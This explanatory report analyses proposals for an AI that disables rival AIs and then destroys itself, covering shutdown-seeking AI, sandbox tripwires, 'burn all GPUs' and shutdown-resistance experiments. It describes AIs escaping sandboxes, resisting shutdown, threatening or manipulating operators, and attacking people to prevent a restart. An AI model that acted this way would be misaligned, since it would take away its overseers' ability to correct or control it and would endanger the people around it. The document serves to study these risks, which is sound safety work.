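# Self-destructing AI, and using one AI to remove others

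## The idea of an AI that removes its rivals and then itself

Some proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe give the job to an AI. In the simplest version, developers build one system that they trust. It disables every other AI that could become dangerous, along with any that people are about to build, and then destroys itself so that no dangerous AI remains.

A *rival AI* is any other AI system, existing or about to exist, that the plan targets. *Removal* means making a rival AI unable to run, by deleting it, disabling its hardware or stopping its construction. *Self-termination* means that an AI permanently shuts itself down, along with all its copies and helper programs.

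### AGI, weights, copies and chips

The proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) define AGI as a system at least as intelligent as a human across many kinds of mental work, and intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They argue from this definition of intelligence that when two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically get its way.

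Today's leading AI models are neural networks. Training one produces a very large file of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A company may run thousands of copies at once, each on a different task, or store the file without running any. Destroying an AI therefore takes more than switching off one machine, which stops one copy and leaves the file intact. An AGI might also create helper programs, which Everitt and colleagues call subagents. These could, for example, be copies of its own code on other machines, and they could keep running after the operators had shut down the original.

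Running a large model takes specialised processors, the best known of which is the GPU (graphics processing unit). Engineers first developed GPUs for drawing images, but they suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. A model's weights can't run without such chips, which makes the chips an obvious target. The factories that make them are another target, and there are far fewer of them. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, put their number at around 200 worldwide, but warned that closing every factory might not be enough, since existing computers may suffice for building an advanced AI.

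### The two worries behind the plan

Most work on AI safety tries to make one system behave well. Turchin and colleagues call this a local solution and contrast it with a global one, which would cover every AI on Earth. A local solution leaves other developers free to build something worse.

In *AGI Ruin*, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that the leading actor has limited time to stop others from building dangerous AI. Because GPUs are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving, he roughly estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. He argues that building a weak, harmless system doesn't help, comparing it to a sponge, which is also harmless but can't stop a competitor who is six months behind.

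In *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Critch (2022) argues against AI companies shutting down their competitors by force, but he agrees that if other AGI projects keep running, one of them will probably produce an unsafe AGI.

Much of the case for removing rival AIs depends on the world being unable to defend itself against them. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, thinks that good AGIs would fail to defend the world in many scenarios, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the good AGIs with enough power. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives the usual reason for the attacker's advantage, which is that a defender must secure many weak points while an attacker needs to succeed only once. But the post treats the balance as an open question for each type of threat, which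 seems right.

The other worry is that the protecting AI would itself be dangerous. An AI able to stop every competent developer, including states that do not wish to stop, must be extremely capable, so Yudkowsky holds that it cannot be safe by being weak. Skills learned for one task also carry over to others. An algorithm that can drive red cars can drive blue ones, and an AI that can find and disable a hidden data centre can presumably find and disable other things. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its operators maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

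This argument is based on what the task demands, not on an experiment, and it assumes that the AI has to do the whole job. Critch disputes that assumption. He has heard dozens of people reason that AGI could cause human extinction, that if the first group to build a safe AGI leaves the others alone, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one, and that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the two premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should develop tools for disabling hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

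### Why most goals favour staying in operation

Even if somebody does build the protector, there is a general reason to expect trouble when it has to end itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the best-known illustration, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. If a machine with the objective of fetching coffee is intelligent enough, it will work out that it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off, so it will have a reason to disable its off-switch. It doesn't need to fear death or be told to protect itself. Russell finds the same pattern in objectives as different as curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

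*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of very different final goals to favour the same intermediate ones. Everitt and colleagues list self-improvement, self-preservation, preserving one's present goals and acquiring resources. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that some people might also give an AI the goal of self-preservation on purpose.

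The tendency has exceptions. Russell wrote that the reasoning applies to "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer builds on that qualification by arguing that an AI whose final goal is its own shutdown does not have this reason to keep running, at least once the means of shutdown are within its reach (see "AI whose main goal is to be shut down").

A protector AI whose objective is that no dangerous AI exists would also have a reason to keep running. As long as people somewhere could build another dangerous AI, the protector would serve its objective better by staying on to deal with it than by shutting down. Designers would have to add self-termination as a separate goal strong enough to override this reason, or enforce it from outside. But Conitzer points out that an AI with the goal of shutting itself down might first release several further AIs into the world to make sure that the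 shutdown had worked.

### The central dilemma

Imagine that the removal succeeds completely. The AI now either ends itself or stays.

If the AI removes its rivals and then itself, the people who built those rivals will still be alive and still know how to build more. Turchin and colleagues discuss a very crude form of removal, in which electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions would wreck unshielded electronics. They conclude that even success would probably be temporary, because civilisation could recover and regain the ability to build AI. Subtler methods would leave more of the industry intact, so the delay would presumably be shorter.

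If the AI stays after removing its rivals, nothing is left that can match its power. Bengio and colleagues explain why this should worry people even if the AI has kept its agreements so far. Agreements between human groups tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. When one side is sure it would win, the other depends on its goodwill, and past encounters between very unequal groups give little reason to rely on that. If the protecting AI's goals turned out to be slightly wrong, no opponent would be able to correct it.

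Less spectacular methods have the same problem. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post about a world in which AIs do obey their owners, doubts that an early AGI could do anything as dramatic as melting the world's GPUs. Instead, the AGI would have to break into existing projects with software and then monitor the world closely to prevent new ones. The sabotage would eventually be finished, but the post gives no end date for the monitoring, and an AI that must keep monitoring cannot destroy itself.

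To soften the dilemma, the AI could stay for a limited period (see "A guardian AI with a fixed term"), or people could use the time after it removes itself to set up inspections and treaties that replace its monitoring. Either way, human institutions would have to be ready in time to take over much of the work. Yudkowsky is doubtful about delay itself, because restraint by all the powerful actors only postpones the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stop worldwide.

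### Seven conditions for success

For the whole plan to work, seven things have to go right. These criteria are this report's own, not an established standard.

1. Ability: the AI can reach every rival AI and disable it. This includes rivals on machines with no internet connection and rivals under the protection of a hostile state.
2. Identification: it can tell a rival AI from other software and hardware. A weather model may run on the same chips in the same building.
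3. Restraint: it harms nothing else on the way, neither people nor the hospitals, power grids and ordinary computers on which they depend.
4. Completeness: it leaves no copies, whether of a rival's weights or of its own. One forgotten backup is enough to break this condition.
5. Self-termination: the AI does end itself when its work is over, and does not find grounds for postponing the end.
6. Lasting effect: nobody soon rebuilds what the AI removed.
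7. Acceptance: other actors neither retaliate nor restart the AI.

Acceptance could fail before the AI has done anything. Turchin and colleagues observe that if an AI from the United States prevents the creation of another in China, international law might treat this as an act of war. A government that saw such a system coming might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Critch adds that the intention alone does harm, because a company known to be planning to forcibly shut down its competitors gives them reason to fear for their safety, race harder and take more risks.

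### How the conditions compound

Suppose that each condition holds with a probability of 90 percent, and that they are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. The probability that all seven hold is then

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478,

or about 48 percent. A plan that looks rather safe at each point is worse than a coin toss as a whole. To bring the whole up to 90 percent, each condition would have to hold with a probability of about 98.5 percent. The 90 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these probabilities, and for ability or acceptance it is probably generous.

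The conditions are not independent, so the correct calculation multiplies the probability of ability by the probability of identification given ability, then by the probability of restraint given both, and so on down the list. If all that is known is that each of the seven conditions holds 90 percent of the time, the probability that all of them hold can be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. It is 90 percent if all seven fail in the same cases, and 30 percent if no two ever fail together, because some condition then fails in 70 percent of cases.

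Meeting one of these requirements can make it easier to meet the others. An AI skilful enough to find every rival is probably also good at telling rivals from harmless systems such as weather models, and an AI with the goals its designers intended is likely to satisfy restraint, completeness and self-termination together. But an AI with the wrong goals may violate all three. Completeness and self-termination also overlap, since a surviving copy of the protector violates both.

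In other cases, the conditions conflict. More thorough removal takes more force and intrusion, which makes retaliation more likely. The sooner the AI ends itself, the sooner somebody can start rebuilding. Leaving a helper program behind to prevent this would make the effect last longer, but the removal would be less complete. These conflicts are smaller versions of the central dilemma, and making the AI more skilled would not obviously resolve them.

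Some failures would be worse than others. If only the lasting effect fails, the world is roughly back where it began, with some time gained but a good deal of damage and resentment. If self-termination fails in an AI that has already shown its ability, the result could be the catastrophe the plan was supposed to prevent. The 48 percent therefore covers only complete success, and the remaining 52 percent covers everything from wasted effort to the end of human control.

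### Three designs

An AI with *self-termination only* shuts itself down, on a set date or when its abilities pass some limit, and leaves every other system alone. Ability, identification and lasting effect hardly matter here, because the AI doesn't try to remove anything else. The remaining questions are whether it really stops, whether any copy or subagent survives, and whether people leave it off. Conitzer worries that developers might restart the system in a version that finds it harder to shut itself down, which would defeat the purpose. Even if the design works perfectly, it deals only with the AI that has it.

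*Removal only* means that the AI disables its rivals but the plan doesn't require it to remove itself. Hunter/killer AI, RAND's name for a tool that would spread through networks to find and erase a runaway AI, fits this category if it isn't designed to delete itself afterward (see "Software built to hunt a runaway AI"). Such a design addresses the worry about other developers but not the worry about the protecting AI itself.

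Only an AI that removes its rivals and then itself has to meet all seven conditions. The closest well-known sketch starts from Yudkowsky's example of an AI that burns all GPUs. He uses the example to show how much power would be required, and says he does not advocate it (see "Destroying the world's AI chips and then stopping"). Few published proposals contain both steps in full, so some of the cases that follow cover only one.

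## AI whose main goal is to be shut down

A *shutdown-seeking AI* is a self-termination-only design in which the AI's main goal is its own shutdown. To get any work out of it, developers make shutdown hard to reach. They hope the AI will work for them while it is too weak to shut itself down, and will shut itself down once it is strong enough to be dangerous.

### Death as a reward of zero

The formal basis comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes the result, receives a number called the reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines how such an agent would treat its own death, using AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a generally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. For technical reasons, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible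 next observations may add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, since a dead agent observes nothing. If the agent expects one observation with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.3 and no others, its probability of dying at that step is the missing 0.1.

They prove that this is equivalent to a more familiar way of modelling death, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave and gets zero reward at every step from then on. Nobody has to program the zero reward, because an agent that observes nothing also receives no reward.

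Whether the agent prefers death therefore depends on what it would collect by living. Suppose it gets −1 at every step forever and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, so that a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of an immediate one, a reward two steps away for 81 percent, and so on. Living is then worth

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10,

and death is worth 0, so the agent seeks death. Now add 2 to every reward. The agent gets +1 per step, living is worth +10, death is still worth 0, and the agent avoids death.

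Normally, adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change an agent's choices, because every option gains equally. Here the agent receives the constant only while it is alive, so only the value of living rises. If the designers modeled death as an explicit state and added 2 to its reward as well, death would be worth 20 and living 10, and the agent would prefer death by the same margin as before.

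Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action leading to certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative, and takes such an action whenever it can if they are always negative. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a similar result without relying on rewards. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley makes six assumptions about an agent's preferences. One is that the agent doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with its off-button, except for what the tampering leads to. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. The only exception is an agent that is exactly indifferent between the two.

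The agent with negative rewards also prefers to die soon. It values death now at 0, death after three more steps at −2.71, and never dying at −10. This suits a designer who wants a quick shutdown, but AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can never learn from its own death. It treats every risk it survives as evidence that the risk was not real, so its estimate of the probability of dying on its actual course falls to zero in the long run, whatever the true probability. An AI that reasoned like this and survived pressing a faulty off-switch would presumably become surer that the switch does nothing, and might then try something more drastic.

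Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a *tripwire*, a mechanism that automatically stops an AI when it crosses a threshold. Designers must specify what triggers an ordinary tripwire, and an intelligent AI may find a way around it. They don't need to specify a trigger for an AI that seeks its own death, because it will destroy itself as soon as it is competent enough. Martin and colleagues warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

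### The unfriendly environment

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson developed the idea into a proposal for useful systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. The AI operates in an "unfriendly environment", which ideally prevents it from shutting down until it develops a dangerous capability. For example, developers worried about hacking can lock the shutdown button in a safe that can only be opened by cracking cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. The AI does the tasks unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down. If the developers are worried about internet access, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website.

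One claimed benefit is that the goal is easy to state. Developers could define shutdown as the AI's computing use falling below a threshold, whereas nobody knows how to define human flourishing precisely enough to make it an AI's objective. Goldstein and Robinson suggest training the AI in an environment with a shutdown button and giving it a large reward for every press.

In a simpler version of the proposal, which has circulated in online discussions, developers tell an AGI that its first objective is to delete itself, then put every obstacle they can in its way. One objection in those discussions is that nobody could train an AI to do this, because it would be gone before it could be rewarded. This objection confuses a running copy of the model with its saved weights. The reward is a score that training software outside the model uses to adjust the weights, so the software can end one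 run, update the saved weights and start another.

But the objection does point to a real difficulty, because every shutdown in training is followed by another run, so the AI never meets a final one. Conitzer mentions experiments in which game-playing agents that sought novelty learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the familiar beginning of the game. Those agents had learned to avoid restarting, which may be a poor guide to how an AI would treat a permanent end. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge a related problem: the AI may learn to care about the button itself, and disconnect the button so that it can press it without shutting down. As a possible remedy, they suggest negative rewards of the kind Martin and colleagues studied.

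Another claimed benefit is that shutdown-seeking AI is less prone to what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. An AI that must make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them. It might make a million, become 99.999 percent confident, and still have a reason to use more resources on checking. An AI that has shut down can't check anything. It also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because if it is still thinking, it can tell that it hasn't. It could therefore take excessive precautions only before it tries to shut down, and most objections to shutdown-seeking AI concern that period.

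Goldstein and Robinson regard the tripwire as perhaps the biggest advantage, because developers don't have to keep watching for a dangerous capability if the AI itself will react to having one. They concede that it doesn't protect against an AI that only pretends to have the goal during testing, or one whose goals later change.

### Manipulating people into pressing the button

If people control the off-switch, a shutdown-seeking AI has a reason to manipulate them into switching it off. Nate Soares and colleagues raised this objection in 2015 in their work on corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. They preferred an AI that is indifferent to its shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson divide the objection into two worries. The manipulation might hurt people, or it might work so well that people keep switching the AI off and never get anything useful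 from it.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that either outcome would show a fault in the environment, which developers could correct. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals draws disturbing ones to get itself switched off, the developers switch it off and change the next version so that misbehaviour is less rewarding than obedience. For example, they might punish misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI enough computing power to stay on but not enough to do anything about it. Goldstein and Robinson think critics would have to show that no effective environment is possible, and they doubt that anyone can show this.

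This seems adequate for disturbing pictures, but not for an AI that can do serious harm. The quickest way to make people shut an AI down may be to frighten or injure them. Most AIs would lose something by doing this, since shutdown would stop them from achieving their goals. A shutdown-seeking AI would get what it wants when people shut it down to end the harm. Shutting it down slowly would restore some deterrence, but only if the operators could contain a hostile AI until the shutdown was complete. If they instead gave in to every credible threat at once, the AI would be useless, because making threats would be an easier way to get shut down than working.

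Goldstein and Robinson also discuss the "safety tax", the usefulness that developers give up for safety. A high tax tempts some firms to skip the safety measure. They suggest that developers could avoid the tax by using shutdown-seeking AIs to test their methods and then deploying AIs with other goals, although the deployed AIs would lack the tripwire.

Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem doesn't require an AI to be neutral about its own shutdown, because he doesn't assume that it is bad for an AI to encourage its shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

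### A weak enclosure inside a strong one

Conitzer's design makes shutdown the AI's first goal and useful work its second, which it pursues only if it fails to shut itself down. The AI runs inside two nested *sandboxes*, which are sealed-off computing environments, and communicates with people through a restricted interface, such as text messages. The developers make the outer sandbox as hard and as slow to escape as possible. They make the inner one weak, so that any AI with nearly dangerous capabilities can escape it. They put a simple, fast and reliable off-switch between the two.

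Each dangerous capability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. If developers fear that the AI will manipulate people, they can include puzzles about what other people think and want, and make solving them easier than manipulating real people. If they fear unrestricted web access, they can set up a public web page and tell the AI that visiting it once will open the inner sandbox or shut the AI down directly.

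The wording of the goal also matters. An AI whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it and stay on, while one whose only goal is to shut down might choose a terrible method, such as blowing up the world. Conitzer proposes combining the two into the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

He then states conditions under which the design would provably work. He describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each capability. For every dangerous list *c*, he assumes that there is a list *a*, lower in every score, such that:

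- (a) an AI with the scores in *a*, or any higher ones, can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) the developers will at some point try out an AI with scores *b*, between *a* and *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful;
- (c) that AI will immediately break out and press the button;
- (d) the developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The informal theorem is that, under these assumptions, the developers never create a dangerous AI. Suppose, for contradiction, that they do, and let *c* be the scores of the first dangerous AI. By (b), they had already tried an AI with scores *b*. By (a), it could break out of the inner sandbox, and by (c) it did so at once and pressed the button. By (d), the developers then stopped creating stronger AIs, so they never created the one with scores *c*, which contradicts the supposition. Conitzer doesn't specify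 that *c* belongs to the first dangerous AI, but doing so rules out that the AI with scores *b* was already dangerous.

### Testing the four assumptions

The logic is sound, so everything depends on the assumptions, which Conitzer himself calls rather strong.

Assumption (a) requires the developers to foresee every dangerous capability and build an easier exit for it. It also limits the skills an exit can require. Suppose hacking and persuasion are the only capabilities, and an AI with 9 for hacking and 2 for persuasion is dangerous. The list *a* must be lower in both scores, say 5 and 1, so an AI with hardly any skill at persuasion must be able to use the exit. If the exit required strong skills in both, a brilliant hacker that can't persuade anyone couldn't use it. Conitzer suggests that the web page might cover manipulation as well, since an AI able to manipulate people could surely get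 somebody to visit a page, but he admits that designers may not get all such judgments right.

Assumption (b) fails if capabilities rise in large jumps. In the same example, developers who go straight from an AI with scores of 4 and 1 to one with 9 and 2 never build the intermediate AI that would have warned them. The design does nothing to keep the steps small. A company that trains its next model while still evaluating the last one may also violate the assumption.

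Some indirect evidence bears on assumption (c). Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models from 2025, since superseded, found a way to continue between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When told to comply with shutdown, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 resisted 0 and 2 percent of the time, respectively, but xAI's Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to shut themselves down, or why the operators wanted them to.

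None of these models had shutdown as its goal, so the results don't test (c) directly. They do show that an instruction to finish a task can override a shutdown. Conitzer describes a similar failure, in which an AI whose earlier training taught it to always complete every objective may postpone its shutdown until it has finished its secondary work, even though its instructions rank shutdown first. Thorstad is less worried by the experiment, because most of the models complied and clearer instructions solved the rest of the problem. If he is right, (c) becomes more plausible, but the shutdown goal also becomes less necessary, since ordinary AIs would stop when asked.

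Assumption (d) is about people, and it looks like the weakest of the four. When the AI shuts itself down, the developers lose a product just as it has become more capable than any before it. They would then be tempted to restart it, and Conitzer fears that competition will make them do so repeatedly, with a stronger inner sandbox each time, until an AI escapes through the outer one. He accepts that a restart could make sense after a careful study of what happened, but he expects that an unanticipated dangerous capability would probably emerge eventually. Goldstein and Robinson, by contrast, treat the chance to fail safely and try again as a main attraction of the approach. Trying again is compatible with (d) only if the next AI is no stronger. If the developers also make escape harder, they may violate (a) as well.

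Both (b) and (d) also have to hold for everyone who could build a dangerous AI, not only for the company that adopts the design.

Conitzer considers a more modest claim, that adding the shutdown goal to other safety methods can help and never hurts, except by wasting some computing. He can't prove this in general either, because an AI that escaped and kept running might turn out to be good for humanity. That exception doesn't matter if people want every uncomfortably capable AI to shut down. The developers then don't need a complete list of dangerous capabilities, because an AI may develop one they foresaw, and shut itself down, before it develops one they overlooked. This is a better argument for the design than the theorem, but it depends on the shutdown goal not creating dangers of its own.

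### Destructive methods and delay

An AI with this goal could be dangerous if it chose a destructive way to shut down. Conitzer proposes making the harmless way much easier than any other. The shutdown button would be close and reliable, the outer sandbox would be slow to escape, and the instructions would state which route the developers prefer. He also suggests research on AIs that change their surroundings as little as possible, although nobody has a precise definition of this to give to an AI.

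Delay is harder to rule out. An AI that can already shut itself down may first rearrange the world so that its plan, or a backup plan, is less likely to fail. Developers can tell it to be quick, but training may teach it something else.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a problem that can arise when developers derive an AI's rewards from human choices. People value some situations for their own sake and others for what they lead to, and the learned rewards mix the two. In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an AI agent had to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned rewards were also high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. An AI that is supposed to shut down might similarly get rewards for steps towards shutdown, and stay on to collect them.

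Suppose shutdown earns a single reward of 1, and training has accidentally attached a reward of 0.2 to every step spent close to the button. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting there forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, twice as much as shutting down. Any accidental reward above 0.1 per step would make the AI wait. The shutdown case is only a thought experiment, and the paper's formal result covers one simple example, but the ladder shows that the mechanism is real. Negative rewards at every step would counteract it, provided training didn't distort them too.

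### Preventing a restart by force

In Martin and colleagues' model, death is permanent by definition. A real AI can run again as long as someone has its weights, so an AI that wants to stay off has a reason to stop anyone who might restart it.

If the agent that gets −1 at every step presses the button now, and people restart it for good ten steps later, its total discounted reward is −10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about −3.49. If it could instead spend four steps making a restart impossible and then shut down, its total would be −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about −3.44, so it would narrowly prefer to do that. It might use those steps to erase its backups or to attack the people who would restore it. In the discussion under *Mr Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a forum post with a similar proposal, one commenter argues that the best strategy for such an AI would be to create a successor, have everyone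 killed and then shut itself down.

Goldstein and Robinson reply to a related worry, that the AI might disempower humanity first because it could get only one attempt at shutdown. They argue that the attack could fail, so a straightforward attempt at shutdown is more reliable, and that people who noticed the attack could let the AI shut down. The same reply applies to restarts. If the AI sees a 5 percent chance of being restarted and a 20 percent chance of losing a fight, it should press the button. But if it is so capable that its chance of losing is only 1 percent, fighting is the better option. The reply therefore works best for a fairly weak AI. This fits Conitzer's plan, in which the AI escapes the inner sandbox well before it is dangerous, but it offers little reassurance if (a) or (b) has failed.

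Developers could also give the AI the goal of a temporary shutdown, so that it doesn't mind a restart. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an AI with further goals might set up cyber defences before it shuts down, to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off. Training might produce an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible, and such an AI would need people to keep restarting it. A promise to delete the weights would remove the motive for violence if the AI could check that people would keep the promise (see "Proving that an AI has been deleted" for the reverse problem, in which people need the evidence).

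### Dependence, wasted effort and the AI's interests

If the tripwire doesn't go off for years, people may come to depend on the AI, perhaps for their survival, and then the AI may suddenly find its way out. They could return to a slightly weaker AI, but if a widely published discovery had made the escape possible, the weaker AI might be able to use it too. Conitzer therefore recommends exits that an AI solves either immediately or never.

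Such exits would also reduce wasted effort, since an AI that keeps looking for a way out does less work. Conitzer thinks developers can set things up so that the AI's best choice, after briefly looking for a way out, is to stop trying for a long time. He also thinks companies will want AIs that make such decisions well. But assumption (c) requires the AI to escape immediately, and an AI that becomes more capable during use, perhaps by reading about a new discovery, may already have stopped trying.

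Another commenter on the Mr Meeseeks post objects that a mind that wishes not to exist might be in something like constant extreme suffering. Someone replies that this intuition probably comes from comparing the AI with suicidal people, and that its wish may be no worse than any other unsatisfied preference. Nobody can currently settle this, but the AI would be useful only while its main wish was unsatisfied.

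### Helping other AIs to shut down

A shutdown-seeking AI might do more than shut itself down. Conitzer points out that it is probably not the only AI in its position, and that under some theories of rational choice, it might be rational to help the others before it stops.

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the action that causes the best results. Under *evidential decision theory*, it should choose the action that would be the strongest evidence of good results. Under *functional decision theory*, it should choose as if it were setting the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including in similar agents.

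Imagine two similar AIs at different companies. Each has a 60 percent chance of shutting itself down alone and a 90 percent chance with the other's help, and giving help lowers the helper's own chance by 5 percentage points. The numbers are invented. Neither AI can observe or influence the other's choice, but because they are so similar, each expects the other to choose as it does with a probability of 90 percent. For an AI that follows evidential decision theory, the chances of its own shutdown are

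if it helps: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.82

if it doesn't: 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.63

The AI therefore helps, even though it cares only about its own shutdown. With these numbers, it would help whenever it thought the other AI was more than about 58 percent likely to make the same choice. Under functional decision theory, it should also help if both AIs run the same reasoning, because its decision then determines what both do.

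An AI that follows causal decision theory doesn't help. Its choice has no effect on whether the other AI helps it, and in either case helping leaves it 5 percentage points worse off. It can agree that helping would be evidence that the other AI will help too, but it doesn't treat producing such evidence as a reason to act.

To prevent this behaviour, Conitzer suggests rewording the goal as "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs", which he thinks might be enough. Help from the other AI would then make the AI fail at its goal, so evidence that help is coming would no longer be good news. The wording leaves open what counts as help. For example, an AI could solve its puzzle with a method that another AI had published. It might even try to stop other AIs from helping it.

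This reasoning gives a shutdown-seeking AI a motive to help only similar AIs, which also want to shut down, so it isn't a general way to get rival AIs removed. An AI that wants to keep running wouldn't help in return, and disabling it would be no evidence that the shutdown-seeking AI will get help from others. The company that owns the disabled AI might also see the help as sabotage.

An AI that wants to be shut down could have a stronger motive to cause harm, depending on what it counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that believes it is identical with all its copies, or with all similar versions, might try to destroy the world to make sure that all of itself had shut down. An AI that identifies only with the program now running would stop while its weights remained on other machines, which fails the condition of completeness. If it also counted its copies and helper programs,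 it would have a reason to track them down. If it counted every model built in a similar way, its targets would include other companies' systems, whether or not those systems wanted to shut down. Designers would have to define what the AI counts as itself precisely, because an error could lead it to attack others.

Wanting to prevent a restart could have a similar effect. If people can rebuild the AI, their chips, factories and expertise are obstacles to its goal. Destroying them would also make the removal of rival AIs last longer, so this motive would help meet the condition of lasting effect but undermine restraint.

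### Removing rivals as the price of shutdown

Developers could also require the AI to remove rivals before it may stop. The Mr Meeseeks post takes its name from a cartoon character that completes a task and then ceases to exist. In the discussion, the proposal's defender says the aim is to raise an AI's capabilities step by step until they are just sufficient for a *pivotal act*, a single action that changes the world enough to prevent later AI catastrophes. If the AI becomes too capable along the way, it shuts itself down.

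This conflicts with the purpose of the tripwire. An AI that can disable every competing project must be good at hacking, persuasion or something equally dangerous, and those capabilities should already have let it escape the inner sandbox. If Conitzer's assumptions hold, nobody builds an AI that could disable them all. The defender hopes to avoid this conflict by using a narrow AI that solves one technical problem, much as AlphaFold solved protein folding, without acquiring dangerous skills elsewhere. Yudkowsky's argument that skills carry over between tasks counts against this.

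A critic in the same discussion doubts that the AI would accept the bargain. The developers build it only because they expect it to work in exchange for shutdown. They would never have built an AI that would predictably refuse, and this AI would have preferred never to exist, so it refuses. Similar reasoning favours helping other AIs, but here it makes the AI useless. The defender answers that the AI should want to do the task for its own sake, only less than it wants to shut down, and that it could perhaps also value having been created.

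The critic replies that each of these additions requires more control over the AI's goals, and that developers with that much control could make the AI want the pivotal act directly. That seems right for an AI that has to remove its rivals. The critic is more sympathetic to using the shutdown goal as a fire alarm, but still doubts it would work. Developers who train stronger and stronger AIs, without knowing which will become superintelligent first, would make each of them want to shut down. If one succeeded in shutting itself down, they would stop building systems at that level until they knew how to control them. The defender agrees that this is the better idea because it needs fewer assumptions.

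## Destroying the world's AI chips and then stopping

The best-known example of an AI removing its rivals by force is "burn all GPUs", which Yudkowsky uses in *AGI Ruin* to illustrate a pivotal act. He doesn't work out the operation in detail, and the idea that the AI should stop afterwards comes from other work on AIs with limited tasks.

### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, reserves the term for events that secure a win or drastically raise its probability. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. Changing the aces in the deck from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. Raising the probability of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very desirable but not pivotal. The definition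 is strict because people might otherwise stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to work on.

A pivotal act doesn't have to solve the whole problem. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers could still fail to make superintelligence safe, but they would have a large speed advantage over the rest of the world. Gaining time can therefore be pivotal if people gain enough to do something they otherwise couldn't.

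### An illustration of the power required

Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he wouldn't actually want anyone to use a powerful AGI to burn all GPUs. The AI would need nanomachines (molecule-sized machines) to hunt down GPUs in a very complicated open environment, and he thinks aligning an AI for that would be needlessly difficult. He picked the example because all the pivotal acts he knows of are outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can publicly support without being dismissed as extreme. If the example outrages anyone, he can truthfully say that he doesn't advocate it.

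Yudkowsky calls the example a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop others from destroying the world. He admits that if it weren't an overestimate, burning all GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act and so the right answer. His denial therefore covers only the method, since he believes somebody has to carry out an act of nearly this size while only a few groups have AGI. Yudkowsky later explained, in the discussion under Critch's post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that he chose the phrase to be frank about how scary such acts are.

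He also uses the example to test proposals for aligning AI, by asking how each would align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He thinks many proposals fail immediately because the system they describe either couldn't do this or would no longer be easy to align.

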